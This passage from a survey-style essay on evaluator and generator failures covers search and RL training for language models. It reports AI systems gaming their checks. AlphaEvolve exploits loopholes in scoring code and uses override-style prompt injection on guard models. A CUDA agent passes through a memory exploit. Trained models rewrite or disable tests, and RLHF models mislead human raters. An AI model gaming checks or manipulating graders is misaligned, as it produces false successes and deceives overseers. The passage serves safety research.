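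*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared complete systems, including the final choice, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-eight was right 72.7% of the time, and the most accurate tree search, a form of beam search, was right 71.9% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text.

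Choosing the highest-scoring next step from more options didn't help either. Accuracy was 71.6% with six options per step and 71.2% with 20. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores near the end of a solution had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, compared with 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since even a perfect estimate of the chance of success predicts the outcome less well when more of the solution is unwritten. Guided search still relies on these early scores, which are the least informative.

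Guided search sometimes does slightly better than best-of-n. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, tested best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring unfinished solution, on grade-school maths. It solved 82.4% of problems correctly, compared with 81.9% for best-of-n, but generated three times as much text.

One paper identifies two problems with step-by-step search. The search treated "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" as separate branches, and noisy scores made it jump between solutions and leave good ones unfinished. Merging equivalent steps addressed the first problem, and training the evaluator differently and averaging several evaluators addressed the second.

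| Change, with the same generator | Right answers | Text generated per problem (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Merge equivalent steps | 83.6% | 880 |
| Less noisy evaluator | 84.7% | 2,250 |
| Both | 85.2% | 870 |

Improving the evaluator raised accuracy about twice as much as improving the search, but merging steps removed almost two thirds of the computation.

### A pruning rule that allows for errors

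A formula by Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, shows how the generator and the evaluator jointly determine the risk of bad pruning. They call a prefix, meaning an unfinished answer, viable if it can still lead to the right answer. (Taken literally, this includes almost every prefix, since the generator could always write that it had made a mistake and start again. The definition is useful only if it means a reasonable chance.)

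Suppose the search keeps only the highest-scoring prefix, and each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. If a round contains v viable prefixes and u non-viable ones, then for any number a,

P(the search keeps a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(a)ᵛ × [1 − Φ(a + γ)ᵘ].

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix would have over any non-viable one without the noise, divided by the noise's standard deviation. The first factor is the chance that noise raises no viable prefix by more than *a* standard deviations. The second is the chance that noise raises at least one non-viable prefix by more than *a* + γ standard deviations, enough to overtake all the viable ones. The table gives the best lower bound for rounds with 16 prefixes.

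| Viable prefixes | γ | Risk of keeping a non-viable prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 1 | at least 4% |
| 2 of 16 | 1 | at least 30% |
| 2 of 16 | 2 | at least 7% |

With the same evaluator, a weaker generator raises the bound from 4% to 30%. Halving the evaluator's noise, which doubles γ, brings it back down to 7%. A weak generator may also write no viable prefix at all. If each prefix is viable with probability 1/8, this happens in 12% of rounds with 16 prefixes. Drawing more prefixes makes this less common, but it also creates more chances for noise to rank a non-viable prefix first.

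Joo and Klabjan leave both components alone and change the pruning rule. Their method, maximin search, keeps the set of prefixes with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities).

The similarity of two prefixes ranges from 0 to 1. The sum covers every ordered pair of prefixes in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. B sets how large an error the system should allow for. If similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the set's scores could contain.

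In the price problem, suppose C and D have a similarity of 0.9 because they make the same kind of mistake, all other pairs have a similarity of 0, and B = 0.5. Keeping C and D has a value of 0.35 − 0.5 × √3.8 = −0.62. Keeping A and C has a value of 0.30 − 0.5 × √2 = −0.41, so the system keeps A. A's score is still far too low, but C and D no longer take both places with the same kind of mistake.

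The remedy guards against errors that similar prefixes share, but the theorem assumes that errors are independent.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small generators and one process reward model, and they report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search. These gains come mostly from two sets of 30 competition problems each. On one of these sets, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% relative improvement but only about two more problems solved. On the two larger sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. Average gains calculated from the published accuracies are also lower than the headline figure, ranging from 3% to 28% across the four combinations of generator and search size.

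On MATH-500, with the Qwen generator and 16 paths, ordinary guided search was right 72.4% of the time, best-of-16 75.2% and maximin search 76.8%. Maximin's gain is modest, but it matters for assigning fault because neither the generator nor the evaluator changed. The evaluator's scores helped or hurt depending on how the system used them, so a swap test for guided search should treat the pruning rule as a separate, replaceable part.

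This doesn't rule out the evaluator as a cause. If its scores were accurate, keeping the highest-scoring prefixes would rarely lose the right path. Maximin search also uses more information from the evaluator than ordinary search does, since it measures similarity with the network's internal features.

Other changes to the search have achieved less. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* trained a second model to predict where the evaluator was unreliable and explored more branches there. This only matched beam search with ordinary instruction-following generators and made results worse with reasoning models.

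### Going back a step

Beam search never returns to a prefix it has discarded. Rohatgi and colleagues study searches that can undo their steps. They start from a simple method that chooses each step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the evaluator's score, and show that small scoring errors add up.

In their example, a generator writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random. The evaluator correctly rules out any string containing *c*, but it overrates every prefix that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters for one letter, but after 1,000 letters the system writes about 524 *a*'s on average, when the intended number is 500 with a standard deviation of about 16. The system still produces only valid strings, but with the wrong probabilities.

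In another of their examples, the evaluator's scores arrive one step late, so a bad step lowers the score only after the next step. A search that only moves forward gets no guidance from these scores, but one that can backtrack could use them to undo the bad step.

The VGB algorithm either adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for it times the score of the resulting prefix. The weight for going back is the score of the current prefix. The search therefore enters an overrated prefix too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two effects cancel. For example, suppose a prefix should score 0.2, and its possible continuations are scored accurately and average 0.2 when weighted by the generator's probabilities. With the correct score, the search goes back from the prefix half the time. If the evaluator scores the prefix 0.4 instead,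 the search goes back two thirds of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can get as close as desired to the intended distribution if the scores of unfinished answers are within a constant factor of their true values and the scores of finished answers are exact. The number of moves in their guarantee grows with the square of the answer's length and the fourth power of the error factor. A's score in the price problem is too low by a factor of nine, which would multiply that number by about 6,600.

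Backtracking corrects the evaluator's mistakes about unfinished answers, but VGB's full guarantee requires exact scores for finished ones. If the evaluator overrates a complete set of instructions for mixing bleach and vinegar, VGB will still favor those instructions. Without exact final scores, the proof guarantees only that most outputs that should be likely don't become too rare.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended distribution of output lengths more closely than the forward-only method, with an average error of 70 versus 92, but it generally needed more computation. The experiment measured how faithfully the system sampled and did not measure harm.

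### When the generator sees what scored well

In evolutionary program search, scores influence the generator more directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to modify a program, then runs the result and scores it with user-supplied code. The better programs go into the prompt for the next round. The model's weights stay fixed, but its proposals increasingly resemble the programs that scored well.

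This can work very well when the scoring code is right. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 maths problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the general point that if the checker is correct, the generator can use any method, from fixed patterns to random search.

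Writing a correct checker is the difficult part. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes came from code that checked a condition only at selected points. For instance, a program might test whether a function is positive at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code.

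A logic puzzle shows how scores can lead a search towards an exploit. Three guards stand in front of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about door A. Cheap language models played the guards. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

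AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win $110. It earned only $83, because the cheap models often got the convoluted questions wrong. Over the next rounds, the wording changed and the winnings rose:

| Wording of the question | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct but convoluted | $83 |
| Same logic, worded more clearly | $94 |
| Asks the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one | $98 |
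| Claims that a system error requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Claims that an override has suspended the guard's role | $110 |

The evaluator scored the legitimate solution too low, then rewarded each move towards manipulation. With more reliable guards, the original strategy would have earned the full $110, and there would have been nothing to gain from tricking them. The generator also contributed, explicitly proposing in its notes to use prompt injection, a way of overriding a model's instructions. This is the adversarial Goodhart effect, which Gao and colleagues thought their models in 2022 were too weak to produce.

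Evaluators can also miss failures when there is no cheating. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that works for grids of every size, but the scoring code tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for all perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

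Georgiev and colleagues also compared generators while keeping the scoring code fixed. On a fairly simple problem, a cheaper language model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost roughly 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. In these experiments, the generator determined how good the legitimate solutions could get, but whether a high score meant a legitimate solution depended on the scoring code.

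One way to rule out false records is to score only what the code can prove. In a search for the largest sofa-like shape that fits through a three-dimensional corridor, the scoring code counted only the parts of the shape that it could verify stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, slightly below the researchers' estimate of 1.84 for the same shape.

Later users have met the same problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that tracks progress as a procedure simplifies a geometric singularity, a point where a shape isn't smooth. In the first few runs, the system exploited data that revealed how many steps the procedure had taken. A program that counts steps can track progress perfectly without measuring anything about the singularity.

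In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, could make code for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. An outside user then found that some of the winning programs had avoided the correctness check (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. It apologized and said it was revising its results. Its later work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduced a stricter set of tests.

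Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such an exploit can work. A program does nothing, but the evaluation code reads its output from reused memory, which can still hold the correct result. The program then appears correct and runs very fast.

The problem also occurs outside evolutionary search. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models could exploit the scoring programs of 323 tasks (16%). The models had only the task description, so a strong generator can find flaws in an evaluator without seeing the scoring code. Like the other exploits here, these are false successes, and they don't show how often a search would produce something harmful.

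## Whether any evaluator can withstand a strong search

AlphaEvolve's users could repair their scoring code each time they found a loophole, and Wachi and colleagues removed about half of the harmful selections at n = 256 by switching to a different reward model. Some researchers doubt that such repairs would be enough against a much stronger search, because replacing one evaluator with another only delays the failure if every realistic evaluator fails under enough pressure.

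### The argument against actor-grader designs

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, the AI researcher Alex Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Robust grading means building an evaluator that a search can't fool. Turner's target is a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the aim is to make diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds a very smart person would expect from a plan. The argument then runs as follows:

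1. The actor looks for the plan with the highest grade.
2. Every grader that people could realistically build gives some bad plans a higher grade than any good plan.
3. A strong enough search finds one of those bad plans.
4. The system therefore chooses a bad plan, however accurate the grader is on average.

In the diamond case, the winning plan might include a message that manipulates the person into expecting an absurd number of diamonds. Turner expects the same problem with goals as simple as moving a strawberry, so he doesn't think the complexity of human values is the cause.

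The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises describe some systems much better than others. Turner has in mind an actor whose main or only goal is the grade. A language model that writes 256 answers for best-of-n writes each one without seeing a score, and the only optimization is the choice at the end, so it differs from Turner's actor. AlphaEvolve comes closer, since high-scoring programs go into its next prompt.

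Whether a grader overrates some bad plans depends on what it grades. A correct program for checking formal proofs accepts only valid ones, however hard anyone searches for an exception (though people can still give it the wrong theorem to check). A grader that predicts what a plan will do in the world can be misled, because a long enough plan can include steps that deceive the person or model doing the grading. Even so, a system that overrates a bad plan doesn't always select it. If the highest possible grade is 1 and many good plans get a 1, a bad plan can at best tie with them, and the risk of selecting a bad plan depends on how many of them also get a 1.

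Systems differ most in how well they fit the premise about strong search. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to favor overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 2.8 with 256 and 4.9 with a million. Turner accepts that the curse is mild in everyday choices, such as picking one of three research projects. He worries about a search over every possible sequence of actions, which would include the grader's worst mistake.

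### Turner's alternative

Turner blames the design pattern rather than any particular grader. He compares a schoolboy who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with one who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates him higher when he spends time near that teacher, so he does more of that and less work. The second boy has no reason to look for such tricks, because they don't get work done.

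On this view, an AI should have values that steer which plans it considers, instead of a grade that it tries to maximize. Those values can be imperfect. A person who loves candy still loves it after losing one of the many small habits that make up the preference, such as salivating at the word "candy". An AI that values diamonds would also avoid fooling itself about them, since it can predict that self-deception leads to fewer diamonds.

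Other researchers have objected that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. Someone still has to give the second kind of AI the right goal, and what counts as right still depends on fallible human judgments. If the errors are large enough, the first kind of AI manipulates its grader, while the second competes with people for resources in pursuit of the wrong goal. Turner answers that small errors do less damage when nothing is searching for them. That seems plausible, but he had only roughly sketched an algorithm for such an AI.

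If Turner's premises hold, replacing one realistic grader with another in an actor-grader design prevents none of the harm, while replacing the actor with one that doesn't pursue grades could prevent much of it. The harm would then count as the generator's fault under the swap test, which is odd because the generator is exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

### Selecting for what looks good

One plan for AI safety is to have AI systems do the research while people judge the results. This requires reviewers who can tell good proposals from bad ones, and alignment researchers also disagree about whether that is realistic.

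Skeptics make a counting argument. There are 2^10,000 documents that are 10,000 bits long. Suppose, for illustration, that 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 look like promising proposals to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those would work. Finding a promising document takes 9,800 bits of selection, and a randomly chosen promising document works with probability 2^−100. Finding one that works takes another 100 bits, which selecting harder for promising looks can't provide, because the reviewer can't tell the working proposals from the others.

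The main objection is that this argument applies to human research too. People's proposals come from the same set of documents, and nobody thinks that only one promising human idea in 2^100 works. The counts matter only if the generator is equally likely to produce each document. If it writes a working proposal 1% of the time and a persuasive failure 4% of the time, a fifth of its promising proposals work, however many documents of each kind exist.

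Skeptics reply that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but usually nobody has optimized them to fool a reviewer. Reviewers implicitly rely on the author to mean well and think like a human, and an AI trained to win approval may do neither. This is a good reply, but it is about the generator rather than the evaluator.

People on both sides accept that when a review is short, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. The more optimistic researchers expect good work to become the easier way to pass once reviews are long enough, because a bad proposal would have to survive every objection from well-informed critics and other AI systems looking for flaws. One skeptical estimate is that 2^300 proposals might pass a quick check during training, 2^250 a day of expert study, 2^200 a month and 2^150 five years. If 2^100 proposals work, they make up at most one in 2^50 of those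 that pass even the five-year review.

Cryptography partly supports both sides. Recognizing an attack on a cipher is easier than inventing one. But researchers took far longer to learn which attacks to look for than to design any one cipher, and they still can't prove that the widely used AES cipher is secure.

By the odds rule, halving the rate at which reviewers accept bad proposals doubles the odds that an accepted one works, a gain of one bit. If bad proposals that pass outnumber good ones by four to one, two bits make the odds even. If the ratio is 2^100 to one, even odds would take 100 bits, more than any realistic improvement supplies. So the claim that evaluation is useless until it is almost perfect is wrong in general, but it can be true for a generator that is very good at persuasion and bad at research.

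No experiment has measured these odds for safety research. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, which somewhat supports the skeptics, but they tested verifiers working alone on questions with known answers.

### Limiting the search with a quantilizer

If strong search is the problem, one remedy is to search less. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes a proposal by MIRI's Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer, the general form of top-quantile selection, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the actions in a trusted base distribution. That distribution could be the actions a person would be likely to take or, for a language model, the generator's own distribution over answers.

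As before, no action's probability can rise by more than a fixed factor, here 1/q, so for any harmful set of actions B

P(quantilizer picks from B) ≤ P(base picks from B)/q.

The same reasoning limits expected cost. MIRI explains that sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including when only one action is costly, so no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. The best strategy under that limit multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by 1/q until they total one, and these actions are the top fraction q of the base distribution. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can both multiply a probability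 by up to 100, but the quantilizer's choice beats 99.5% of the base distribution on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

The guarantee holds for any evaluator, so it depends on the generator. Suppose a generator writes a disastrous plan once in ten million draws, and its users can accept one disaster in 10,000 uses. For an easy task, it writes a good plan once in 100 draws. If the evaluator ranks the good plans at the top, setting q = 0.01 is enough to select one, and the risk of disaster is at most one in 100,000, which the users can accept.

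For a harder task, the same generator writes a good plan only once in a million draws. Finding one requires q to be about one in a million, which raises the limit on the risk to 10%, even though the chance of writing a disaster hasn't changed and the evaluator may be just as good. In general, the limit is the generator's rate of disasters divided by its rate of good plans. To restore an acceptable limit, the generator would have to write good plans at least once in 1,000 draws or disasters at most once in ten billion.

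An actual evaluator might rank the disasters low and keep the risk far below 10%. But the users would then be trusting the evaluator again, which the quantilizer was meant to avoid.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. Two separate choices from the top eighth can make a particular pair 64 times as likely, while a single choice from the top eighth of all pairs can make it at most 8 times as likely. This matters if harm comes from the combination. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, while another computer records each decision as a 1 or a 0 and later runs the record as software. A long sequence of ordinary trades could then spell out a dangerous program.

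### When ordinary behavior has hidden benefits

Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the score misses, but a score can also miss benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens then. Suppose the true reward in the base distribution is on average at most k below the proxy reward, and the proxy never underrates any action by more than m. The quantilizer then guarantees

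expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q − m(1 − q)/q.

If k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the true reward is at most 1 below the proxy when m = 0, but could be 10 below when m = 1. This is because hidden benefits in the bottom 90% of actions could have masked large hidden losses in the top 10%, and the quantilizer would keep the losses and discard the benefits. If m has no limit, the possible losses have no limit either, and Carey proves that plain imitation then has the best guarantee.

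Carey tested the method on three computer games, using recordings of people playing. In one game, the true goal was to keep a one-legged robot hopping forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A system that maximized the proxy leaned over and fell. In video pinball, the proxy was the score, and the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximizers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat a system that imitated the players only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. A lack of examples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games. These results measure game performance, not harm, and they show how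 much a quantilizer depends on its base distribution in practice.

### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize the worry about strong search as a theorem. They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy reward must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. The AI knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about.

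A result counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold v, which lies between two reference points. The first is the expected true reward of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or people's preferences. For a robot, this might mean random movements, so that it falls over and does little good or harm. The second is the best expected true reward from a capable AI that maximizes a goal unrelated to people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect that to be far worse, because the AI would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

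Let b be the expected true reward from the unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. Let c be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/c) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

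The part in brackets is related to the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/c appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be possible. The proxy has to rank an acceptable outcome first in nearly every group, since any of them might be the possible one.

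With invented values of v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the term in brackets is about 4 bits. If c is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the roughly 65,000 choices that Stiennon and colleagues collected supply at most about 65,000 bits. The result depends mostly on c, because making b a thousand times smaller raises the term in brackets only to about 9 bits.

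The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the AI learns about its environment, and that the AI then maximizes the proxy perfectly. It also assumes that knowing the true reward gives no information about which outcomes are possible. Most importantly, it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that people dislike one blackout wouldn't help to predict whether they dislike another.

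Marklund and colleagues recognize this last problem and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with the same true reward, where c is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cluster. They argue that c may still be tiny, because similar outcomes are often possible or impossible together. But if one cluster contained every future in which the power grid keeps running, a capable AI could almost always reach it, so c would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that real preferences are too complicated to specify. It also limits only average performance, although Aouad and colleagues describe the result as catastrophe with high probability.

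Another theorem covers a weaker optimizer, which is rewarded by the proxy but penalized for moving away from the best uninformed policies. With any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimization make the result better than those policies. This fits the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is, how to find the right strength, or whether a proxy learned from data would work. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the AI acts, which their impossibility result doesn't cover.

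A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), compares an AI's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. It measures how far the results fall from that baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase does worse than no robot, but its results are still close to the baseline on this scale. Most failures in the best-of-n experiments, such as wrong maths answers, would also be close to it.

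### What a few hundred samples can reach

Best-of-n with a few hundred samples satisfies only some of the premises behind these arguments.

| Premise | A few hundred samples | A much stronger optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| The system favors high scores | Yes, but only among finished answers | Yes, also when deciding what to propose |
| Some bad outputs outscore good ones | Often | Almost always, unless the evaluator can prove its verdicts |
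| The search finds those outputs | Only if the generator writes them fairly often | Even if the generator would almost never write them |
| The system finds the best-scoring outcome of all | No | Marklund and colleagues assume this |

If the generator writes an exploit once in 1,000 draws, the exploit can reach the user at most 23% of the time when there are 256 candidates, no matter which evaluator chooses among them. That limit falls to 0.026% if the generator writes the exploit once in a million draws, and to practically zero at once in a billion.

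KL divergence is another way to compare the strength of searches. A system needs a KL divergence of log(1/p) to return a particular output every time, where p is the generator's probability for that output. Best-of-256 reaches at most about 4.5, so it could guarantee an output only if the generator already wrote it at least once in about 95 draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that training a generator by reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 on tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. A divergence of 10 is enough to guarantee an output that the original generator writes once in 22,000 draws.

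The failures measured with a few hundred samples don't depend on extremely rare exploits. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, the reward model selected between fairly common kinds of answers, and using a better reward model made a large difference. Turner's argument gives little reason to stop improving evaluators for systems like this one.

The small number of samples is less reassuring when scores steer each step of the search, because those steps can make a rare output many times more likely. It also offers little protection against a generator that can work out what its evaluator overlooks, as the frontier models in Zhong and colleagues' tests sometimes could. Such a model can write an exploit on its first attempt, even if a weaker model would need a billion random draws.

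## How training carries the evaluator's errors into the generator

A generator may also write exploits on its first attempt because earlier training rewarded it for them. Developers often train a generator on outputs that an evaluator selected, or use the evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Either way, the evaluator's errors change what the generator proposes, and the change remains even if developers later replace the evaluator.

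### Two rounds of training on the winners

Suppose 1% of a generator's answers exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which scores every exploit above every honest answer. The developers run best-of-16 on many prompts, train the generator to imitate the winners, and then repeat the process with the new generator. In the first round, an exploit wins whenever at least one of the 16 candidates is an exploit, which happens 14.9% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If training copies the winners perfectly, the next generator writes an exploit in 14.9% of single draws.

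| Generator | Exploits in single draws | Exploits among best-of-16 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 14.9% |
| After one round | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| After two rounds | 92.4% | practically 100% |

Two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-256, because each second-round winner is the best of 16 first-round winners. After k rounds, the share of exploits is 1 − 0.99^(16ᵏ). One round of best-of-n can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to n, and k rounds can raise it by up to nᵏ. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so the probability may grow more slowly.

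Suppose that after two rounds the developers release the generator as a chatbot that writes one answer to each question, and someone runs a swap test on it.

| Change | Exploits in single draws |
|---|---|
| None | 92.4% |
| Install a perfect evaluator after training | 92.4% |
| Go back to the original generator | 1% |
| Repeat the training with a perfect evaluator | practically 0% |

Judging by the first two swaps, the generator is entirely at fault, since an evaluator has no influence when there is only one candidate. Even if a perfect evaluator chose among 16 candidates from the chatbot, the chatbot would still return an exploit 28% of the time, because in those cases all 16 would be exploits. Only the last row shows that the flaw began in the evaluator. A swap test for a trained system therefore has to repeat the training, just as one for guided search has to repeat the search.

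### A training set with 1.2% cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case that resembles this example. In its number puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks the solution, and it can edit both. If it rewrites the test to accept anything, it earns the proxy reward without solving the puzzle.

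The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating. The team trained smaller models to imitate the whole set, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the same flawed test as the reward.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when the imitation stage came first, it cheated on 96.3% of puzzles in the final evaluation. When the team removed the cheating examples from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The cheating rates measure how often the model produced false successes and don't measure harm.

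All three runs used the flawed test as the reward, so the difference between them came from what the generator had learned before reinforcement learning. But the cheating examples were in the training data only because the same test had passed them, so the evaluator's error shaped the generator's behavior first through the data and then through the reward.

The generator's own tendencies also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after training on the contaminated data. Two of the eight models the team tested without the imitation stage still learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disabled the test.

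### When right answers and exploits earn the same reward

In the best-of-16 example, the evaluator prefers exploits to honest answers. A pass-or-fail test gives both the same reward, so it isn't obvious why exploits should gain ground. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when they do. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

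Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the simplest possible generator, training adjusts three separate numbers, one each for right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The general formula from Moya and colleagues then reduces to

rate of change of log[q/(1 − q)] = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Wrong answers that the evaluator accepts increase faster than right answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers, because training reinforces what the generator writes often.

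Accepted errors can also grow from a minority because a real network doesn't adjust each kind of answer separately. An update that favors right answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. This could happen, for example, if one trick gets accepted on every problem while each honest solution works on only one. Moya and colleagues call this effect correctness-to-hack leakage.

A test of the theory used a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right only in those two. The model started from a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2%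 were right.

### Learning to convince people

Human evaluators also have blind spots, and a generator can learn to exploit them without any contact during training with the people it will later mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model of human judgments, trained either on ratings of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

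The team then paid people to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
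| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

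Wen and colleagues also ran something close to the swap test that repeats training. When they rewarded the models for correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to mislead. The result concerns only wrong answers from models that are now old and small, judged by evaluators under tight time limits.

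Later work replaced the human standard with detailed checklists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training against a weaker and a stronger verifier, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% and 92% of the time, respectively. Under the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's ratings improved much less and then leveled off. The stronger verifier reduced this exploitation, but the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the verifier newly credited as met.

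### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

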